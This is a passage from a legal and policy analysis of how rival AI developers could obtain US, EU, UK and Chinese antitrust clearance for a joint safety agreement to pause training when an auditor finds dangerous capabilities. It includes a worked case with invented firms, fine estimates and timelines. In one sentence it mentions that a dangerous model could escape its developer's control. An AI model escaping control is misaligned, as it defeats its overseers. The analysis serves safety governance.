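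The DOJ denied that anyone had given such an instruction and said it had only asked the division to postpone one meeting about a specific investigation. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and it is unclear whether any other work stopped. But neither Canada's bilateral agreement with the United States nor its membership in the 2020 framework would have prevented the DOJ from quietly cooperating less. Developers who needed the DOJ's help in Brussels would face the same risk during a US dispute with the EU.

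Such a dispute is easy to imagine, because the US government has been fighting the EU over technology rules. In August 2025 the FTC's chair warned American technology companies that they might break US law if they weakened Americans' privacy or restricted their speech to comply with European or British rules. That December the US trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies, naming Mistral among others. The State Department then barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's technology rules.

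This did not end the 1991 agreement, which either side can terminate with 60 days' notice, but it may make a request about AI harder to present. European officials who have spent two years hearing that their rules unfairly target American companies might treat an American request for a safety agreement as another such complaint. The developers could answer that they were asking to sell less in Europe for a while, an unusual request from a protected industry.

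International bodies offer a calmer place for general discussion. They cannot approve an agreement, but they could help authorities develop a common view of threat sharing or joint testing. The OECD has promoted cooperation between competition authorities for decades, and its recommendations underlie both the 1991 agreement and the 2020 framework. The International Competition Network, a forum of competition authorities, produced a 2019 framework on fair procedures that the DOJ lists among its agreements. President Trump ordered withdrawals from 66 international organisations in January 2026, but not from either of these.

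At the September event where Teresa Ribera defended competition as a protection against AI risk, a top US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360. This falls far short of support for a pause, but it suggests that developers could meet with American enforcers now, before Congress passes anything, and ask them to include the European Commission in the conversation.

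### What Congress could put in the statute

Congress could make the Antitrust Division the certifying agency. The division would then negotiate under existing agreements with foreign authorities about its own decision. It could explain why it had accepted one term and rejected another, and could change the certificate if the Commission raised a good objection. This is the fastest option because no foreign government would have to recognise a new partner.

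The division would need help with the science, so the statute could require the Commerce Department's AI standards centre to write a report on the danger, the models that present it and the least restrictive way to reduce it. The statute should also let the division publish as much of the report as security allows. Some antitrust officials would dislike approving agreements that they might otherwise prosecute, but the DOJ already does something similar when it answers requests for business review letters.

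The FTC could do the same job, but it would still have to coordinate with the DOJ, which could bring its own case unless the statute prevented it. Making the FTC responsible for certificates would also separate them from the Attorney General's existing work on exemptions. Congress has little to gain from choosing the FTC unless it distrusts the DOJ's leadership much more than the FTC's.

Another option is to let Commerce issue the certificate but require the Attorney General's agreement, as the law does for exporters. People who understand the models would then make the technical decision, and the Antitrust Division would still have a formal role. Congress should not copy the rule that treats the Attorney General's silence as agreement, because European officials would then have no stated reasons to discuss. An AI statute should require signed reasons that address the effect on competition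 both abroad and at home.

Shared responsibility could also cause trouble during negotiations. Suppose the Commission told the Antitrust Division that it would accept a three-month pause with an exception for models that passed their tests. The division could not promise that change if Commerce controlled the terms. The statute would need to let the two agencies amend a certificate quickly, without requiring the companies to file a new application.

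Congress could instead give Commerce, or a new AI agency, its own powers to share evidence and negotiate with foreign competition authorities. This makes sense if Congress expects certificates to become routine over many years. A specialised agency could develop knowledge of the technology and build relationships abroad, as the DOT did with airlines. It would need authority to exchange confidential information under protections similar to those in the 1994 Act, and a budget to hire people who know competition law.

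But Congress cannot order the Commission to treat the new agency as a counterpart. A binding agreement would take time on the European side too. The Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that the Commission had lacked the power to conclude the 1991 agreement by itself, and the EU's member governments had to approve it the following year. The two sides began negotiating the air transport agreement in 2003 and signed it about four years later. A developer that wanted to pause in 2027 would probably have finished the pause, or given up on it, before the new agency had a counterpart to negotiate with.

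Whichever agency Congress chooses, the Schiff–Banks bill should be corrected to let the DOJ, with the companies' consent, show their notice to foreign authorities and discuss it. The statute could also fill the gap in Article II by requiring the US government to notify the Commission and the CMA when it receives an application that affects their markets. Congress could add both provisions without deciding who should issue certificates or whether to have them.

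## Running a coordinated clearance: the steps and a worked case

No authority offers a single procedure for clearing an AI safety agreement in several countries. The companies would have to coordinate the reviews themselves, by getting each authority to consider the same agreement at about the same time. Companies already do this for mergers, so merger review is the best source of practical advice.

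### Three developers and an auditor

Larkfield, Halden and Orrin are three invented American AI developers. Larkfield belongs to a group with the same revenue as Alphabet had in 2025. Halden's annual revenue is $40 billion and Orrin's is $10 billion. All three sell their models in the EU and the UK. None sells models in China, but Larkfield's group earns $5 billion a year there from advertising and software.

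They want to sign a two-year agreement. An independent auditor would test their models during training and share the results with all three. If the auditor found that a model could attack a power grid without human help, all three would stop training models of that size or larger for up to five months, or until the auditor was satisfied with the safeguards.

The pause resembles a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) assesses that scheme under US law. Felstead finds it more defensible if each developer signs a separate contract with the auditor, but notes that one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. Separate contracts would help less in Europe, where the Commission could treat them as a concerted practice and fine the auditor for organising it.

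Suppose that Congress has passed an AI certificate law that copies the 1982 export procedure but lets officials weigh safety.

### What carries over from merger review

When several authorities review the same merger, their decisions are usually compatible. The OECD paper *Challenges and sources of divergence in cross-border merger review* (García Pabón and Hogg, 2024) cites a study of 20 decisions from parallel reviews by the Commission and the CMA. Both authorities cleared half of the deals unconditionally and another quarter with remedies that covered both territories. Only four deals had different outcomes, and those outcomes did not conflict.

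Microsoft's purchase of the games publisher Activision went less smoothly. In 2023 both authorities worried about its effect on cloud gaming. The Commission accepted ten-year licensing promises, but the CMA rejected the same offer and blocked the deal. The CMA cleared a revised version later that year.

The method transfers imperfectly to AI safety agreements, mainly because companies don't have to notify authorities of them. A merger filing normally sets a deadline for the authority's decision, but the Commission can decline to give guidance on an agreement. Companies also usually have to wait for approval before completing a large merger, whereas nothing would stop the three developers from starting their pause immediately, so they would have to choose to wait.

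Merging companies also want the same outcome and will soon be one business. Larkfield, Halden and Orrin would remain rivals, and any of them could report the others to reduce its own fine. Finally, merging companies can often satisfy several authorities at once by selling a factory or a brand, but the developers have nothing similar to sell.

### Step 1: map where the companies sell

Annual accounts are a starting point, and Alphabet's show 2025 revenue of $194.2 billion in the United States, $117.2 billion in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and $67.7 billion in Asia-Pacific. These figures are too broad for a competition lawyer, who needs sales by country for each product that uses the models.

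The map should include indirect sales. Executives on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) said that more than 120,000 businesses, including Airbus, used the company's Gemini models, and that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini technology. A pause at Google could therefore affect people who have never bought anything from Google. The map should also show where each developer trains its models, since a training site in Britain could make it easier to bring the pause under UK law.

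Many other countries have competition laws, and more than 20 authorities reviewed the 2017 merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. The three developers could start with the largest markets, because smaller authorities sometimes prefer to see what larger ones decide. García Pabón and Hogg report that in the Dow merger, Australia and Chile relied on the remedies the Commission had obtained.

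Sales also determine the possible fines. The table uses the EU and UK ceiling of 10% and China's range of 1% to 10%. The group's revenue is the $402.8 billion that Alphabet (2026) reported for 2025.

| | Larkfield's group | Halden | Orrin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue | $402.8 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| EU ceiling | $40.3 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| UK ceiling | $40.3 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |
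| China, if "turnover" means sales there | $50 million to $500 million | Up to about $700,000 | Up to about $700,000 |
| China, if "turnover" means worldwide sales | $4.0 billion to $40.3 billion | $400 million to $4 billion | $100 million to $1 billion |

The maximum EU and UK fines for Larkfield's group add up to $80.6 billion, about three-fifths of Alphabet's 2025 profit. The group would struggle to present its AI laboratory as a separate business if, like Alphabet, it recorded shared research on general AI models as a group-level cost. Both maximums depend on revenue in the year before the authority's decision, so Halden's would double if its revenue doubled during the investigation.

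China's multiplier for extremely serious violations could in theory raise the group's fine to about $201 billion, though SAMR would first have to show an effect on competition in China.

The EU fine would probably depend more on AI sales than on the group's size. Suppose Larkfield and Halden each sell $10 billion of AI services a year in the EU, and Orrin sells $2.5 billion. The Commission could count the full two years of the agreement even if the auditor never triggered a pause, because a restriction by object can break the law without being carried out. If it took 20% of annual sales for each year and added another 20%, the fines would be 60% of annual sales, or $6 billion each for Larkfield and Halden and $1.5 billion for Orrin, before any adjustments. The ceilings would then reduce Halden's fine to $4 billion and Orrin's to $1 billion, but Larkfield would pay the full $6 billion.

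### Step 2: split the agreement by legal risk

The developers should divide their plan into parts that can operate separately. Otherwise, an objection to the pause could hold up the testing.

| Part | What would happen | Risk in the EU and UK | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private results | The auditor gives each developer the results for its own models | Very low | At once |
| Hazard warnings | The auditor tells all three what danger it found and how to test for it, without naming the model | Low | At once, after a lawyer checks each warning |
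| Shared results | Each developer sees its rivals' full results | Substantial, because the results reveal what unreleased models can do | After guidance from the authorities |
| Individual pause | A developer decides alone to stop training a model that fails | Very low | At once |
| Joint pause | The other two must stop as well | High | After the authorities have answered |

Leaving out names would not make the warnings very anonymous, because the group would have only three members. Halden would know that any warning about someone else's model concerned either Larkfield's or Orrin's. The auditor could make guessing harder by also testing models from outside the group, or by leaving out details that suggested a release date.

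Separate documents would not be enough if the developers made one part depend on another. If Orrin could receive hazard warnings only by joining the pause, the Commission would have good reason to judge the two together. Other joint projects can have their own agreements later. An earlier paper by Felstead lists several, such as sharing computing power for safety work and building models specifically for safety tests.

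### Step 3: open talks abroad before filing in Washington

When a merger needs review in both the US and the EU, the US-EU Merger Working Group's *Best Practices on Cooperation in Merger Investigations* recommends that companies generally discuss timing with the authorities before filing in either jurisdiction. Early discussion matters even more for an AI certificate, because the Commission could otherwise learn about the pause from the Federal Register.

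Competition officials also know that merging companies sometimes file first where they expect a quick approval, then use that approval to pressure other authorities. A developer that arrived in Brussels with a finished US certificate would seem to be doing the same. Approaching the Commission early lets it influence the terms, which should make its officials more willing to help.

The three developers should give every authority the same short description of the agreement and ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division to join the first call with the Commission. They should leave out confidential information at this stage.

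The US government normally has 90 days to decide. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an applicant can request a 45-day fast route but may wait ten days to learn whether it is available, so the fast route can take 55 days. The European and British routes have no deadlines, and China has no formal route.

The timetable below assumes that the Commission needs nine months from the first contact. This is a guess, because the Commission has issued too few letters to show how long one usually takes.

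| Month | United States | European Commission | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Talks with the Antitrust Division and Commerce | Confidential talks | Talks with the CMA and the minister's department | Legal advice for Larkfield's group |
| 2 | Companies draft the application | Companies request a guidance letter | Companies request an exclusion order | Possible informal approach to SAMR |
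| 6 | Companies file and the 90 days begin | Commission asks questions | Officials draft the order | Nothing to file |
| 8 | Commerce sends a draft certificate to the Attorney General | Officials give preliminary views | Minister decides | Nothing to file |
| 9 | Certificate due | Letter, if the Commission gives one | Order in force, if the minister made one | No formal clearance |

If the companies had filed everywhere in month 0, they could have received their US certificate in month 3. For the next six months, that public certificate would have described a pause that no European authority had accepted.

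Under the merger practices, American and European officials consult each other before important steps, such as the Commission sending formal objections. For a certificate, the important dates would be around day 60, when Commerce sends the draft to the Attorney General, and day 80, the Attorney General's deadline to object. The Commission should give its views before day 60, while Commerce can still easily change the draft.

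Merging companies can slow one review to let another catch up. They can negotiate a timing agreement with the US agency, and they may be able to extend the EU review by up to 20 working days, according to Mondaq's *Competition Agencies in the United States and Europe Publish Revised Best Practices*. The three developers could agree to give Commerce another 30 days, but they could not make the Commission go faster. If the Commission hadn't answered by month 10, they would have to withdraw their US application or accept a certificate without using it for the joint pause.

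### Step 4: sign confidentiality waivers

American officials can tell the Commission that they are looking at a case and what they think of it. They generally cannot discuss a company's confidential test results or release plans unless the company signs a waiver. The Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice have a standard waiver form for mergers and other civil cases, the *Model Waiver of Confidentiality* (2015).

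Signing a waiver is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice say in their guidance on the form that refusing will not prejudice the outcome of an investigation, though it may cause delay or make inconsistent decisions more likely. A waiver is most useful near the start of a case. It covers only the authorities the company names, and the authorities cooperate under it mostly through conversation. The company normally signs a separate waiver for each foreign authority and submits them all together.

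In the invented case, the three developers and the auditor would each sign one waiver for the US antitrust agencies, one for the Commission and one for the CMA, making 12 in total. They would sign four more for Commerce because the standard form doesn't cover it.

The form would also need new wording, because it covers information that the agencies obtain in connection with an investigation, and an application for a certificate is not an investigation. Managers at the DOJ or the FTC have to review any departure from the standard text, so the lawyers should raise the change in month 0.

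US law can protect advice from a company's own lawyers, but EU competition law generally does not. The Commission will accept a clause that keeps such advice out of a waiver, according to the Department of Justice's *FAQs on the US-EU Merger Working Group's Best Practices on Cooperation*. The clause stops the Commission from passing the advice to American officials, but not from reading it. Outside lawyers qualified in the EU should therefore write the frankest assessments of the pause.

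A waiver lets authorities share a company's information with each other, but not with its rivals. Each developer should send its training schedule and test results to the authorities separately, so that Halden never sees Orrin's.

The developers should probably leave SAMR out of the waivers. Detailed results about a dangerous model could help an attacker, and US export controls might prohibit sending them to China. If the developers approached SAMR, they could give it the same short description the other authorities received.

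Waivers are less common worldwide than transatlantic practice suggests. In a survey for the ICN and OECD's *Report on International Co-operation in Competition Enforcement* (2021), a third of authorities said they never obtained waivers in merger cases, and 40% said they never coordinated remedies or sanctions. The developers should ask each authority what it can legally do with a waiver before spending weeks negotiating one.

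### Step 5: align the certificate with the foreign answers

Suppose the Commission's officials say informally that they could accept a joint pause of three months but not five, and only if each developer could resume as soon as its own model passed the tests. Suppose also that a British minister is willing to make an order if AISI, the government's AI testing body, confirms the auditor's findings. The companies can satisfy both by changing their US application to limit the pause to three months, let each developer resume once its model passes, and require AISI's confirmation.

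A certificate for five months would be of little use to them because the strictest authority would effectively set the terms. García Pabón and Hogg observe the same pattern in mergers, where the result usually matches the most conservative decision.

Under the export law, a certificate must already specify any terms that the Secretary of Commerce or the Attorney General considers necessary to ensure that the conduct meets the law's standards, according to the text published by GovInfo. An AI statute should also allow terms that reflect what foreign authorities will accept.

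One authority can also adopt another's conditions. When Agilent bought Varian, another maker of laboratory instruments, the Australian authority cleared the deal after the companies promised to comply with the Commission's remedies. An AI certificate could similarly require the developers to follow the conditions in the Commission's letter.

An authority that has to decide first can leave its terms open to change. In February 2022 South Korea's competition authority approved Korean Air's merger with Asiana, but planned to finalise the remedies after other authorities had decided. It had already held about 30 calls with authorities in eight jurisdictions, but the US review was still unfinished in August 2024. A certificate with a similar review clause would let the US government adjust the terms later, but the developers might have to wait years for the final terms.

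Some conditions cannot be reconciled. The Commission might insist that Mistral receive the same shared test results as the American developers, while the US government classified those results as secret. The developers would then have to stop sharing the results with each other, though the private results and individual pauses could continue.

### Step 6: hold back the joint pause

The agreement should state that the joint pause does not take effect anywhere until the developers have the US certificate, the Commission's letter and the British order. Until then, no developer should promise to pause if a rival's model fails a test.

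If a model crossed the danger threshold in month 4, the auditor would tell the model's developer and the government. The developer could stop training at once. After a public warning, the other two developers could each decide what to do without discussing it. This would be less safe than the joint pause, since one or both of them might continue.

A joint pause in training that starts in the United States when the certificate arrives cannot easily be confined to that country, because a developer trains a model once and then sells access to it everywhere. Alphabet, for example, uses Gemini in its search engine, office software and cloud services. If it stopped training its next model in an American data centre, customers in Munich would wait just as long as customers in Chicago.

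Moving the training abroad would not help either. If Larkfield continued training in Finland to serve Europeans, it would create the model that the pause was supposed to prevent, and that model could still be stolen or escape its developer's control. A delay in release is different, because a developer can make a finished model available in one country and block it in another.

The developers have three main ways to deal with a country that has not approved the joint pause.

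| Approach | Where it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agreement where it is unlawful | Shared results and delayed releases | Suspending a training pause for one large market ends it everywhere |
| Limit the agreement to US operations | Delayed releases in the United States | A US training pause still affects foreign customers |
| Leave the market | Countries where the developers sell little | Very expensive in the EU, and unlawful if rivals agree to leave together |

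A vague suspension clause, such as "this agreement applies only where lawful", would give the developers almost no protection. They would have to decide for themselves whether the pause was lawful in Germany, and the Commission would look at what they actually did. A useful clause would name the countries and the parts of the agreement that it suspends, and would take effect automatically on a specified event, such as the Commission opening a case. Each developer would then decide alone what to do, without telling the others when it planned to resume.

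The clause could work well for shared results. If the Commission objected, the auditor would send each of the three developers only its own results and no longer its rivals'. For the joint pause, the developers would have to choose between a clause that ended the pause worldwide and one that left them exposed in the EU. They should choose the first, because under the second any participant's lawyers could advise it to abandon the pause halfway through. A safety researcher might reasonably object that the first clause lets the Commission veto a pause in American training runs.

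Limiting the agreement to US operations could work for a delayed release, if the developers were willing to sell Europeans a model they were withholding at home. The limit would change little for a pause in training, because most training already takes place in the United States.

Leaving the EU would cost Halden $10 billion in annual sales to avoid a fine of at most $4 billion. It also wouldn't prevent a fine for anything Halden had done before it left. If the three developers agreed to leave together, they would jointly withhold every model they sold in Europe, a more serious restriction than the pause. European businesses could still feel the effects through foreign products built on the developers' models.

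Threatening to leave would probably not help either. Merging companies sometimes make this threat to authorities in small countries, and García Pabón and Hogg find that it generally does not change the outcome. Those authorities can sometimes exclude their country from the merger by requiring the companies to sell the local business. The Commission could not exclude Europe from a training pause in that way.

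If the Commission had not answered by month 10, the developers should abandon the joint pause in its current form. They could keep the private results, the hazard warnings and their individual pauses, and take the auditor's evidence to governments that could order a halt.

### Step 7: monitor and renew

Suppose instead that all the approvals arrive and the agreement begins. Each approval will be based on particular facts, which may soon change. The developers should tell all the authorities on the same day if they replace the auditor, admit a new member, change the danger threshold or start training a much more capable kind of model.

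In the United States, an amendment that Commerce approves takes effect from the date the government counts the application as submitted, according to CustomsMobile's *Amending the certificate*, a copy of the federal regulation. The protection can therefore cover the waiting period, but the developers won't know whether they have it until Commerce decides. Backdating the US amendment would not make their conduct lawful in Europe, so they should wait for the foreign answers before using the new terms.

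An independent lawyer should attend every call about the joint pause and keep a record of who stopped, when, and on what evidence. The record would help the developers prove they had stayed within the approved terms.

If another review would take nine months, the developers should begin work on renewal 15 months into the two-year agreement. The renewal request should include what the auditor found and whether any pause made a model safer, because an authority that originally accepted a forecast will probably want evidence before it renews.

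### Signs that the clearance is failing

Some problems should make the developers stop and reconsider before they go any further:

- **The US government issues the certificate before talks begin abroad.** The developers should leave the joint pause switched off and be ready to seek an amendment. They should not present the certificate to the Commission as a finished deal.
- **Two authorities demand conflicting conditions.** The developers should ask for a joint call under the waivers. If that fails, they should drop the part of the agreement that caused the conflict.
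- **The authorities have different versions of the agreement.** This can happen by accident when three legal teams edit the same document. One outside law firm should keep the official text and send every change to every authority.
- **The officials in the talks cannot make the decision.** The developers should ask to meet the people who can, such as the minister's staff for a British exclusion order.
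- **A developer starts to behave as if the pause were already in force.** If Orrin postpones a training run because it expects Halden to do the same, the Commission could treat this as a concerted practice. Orrin should make its own decision and record its reasons.
- **The three developers start negotiating over a test result.** The auditor should decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. If Larkfield persuades the others to overlook its failed test in return for a favour later, the pause has become a bargain between competitors over who may train, and no authority will have approved that.
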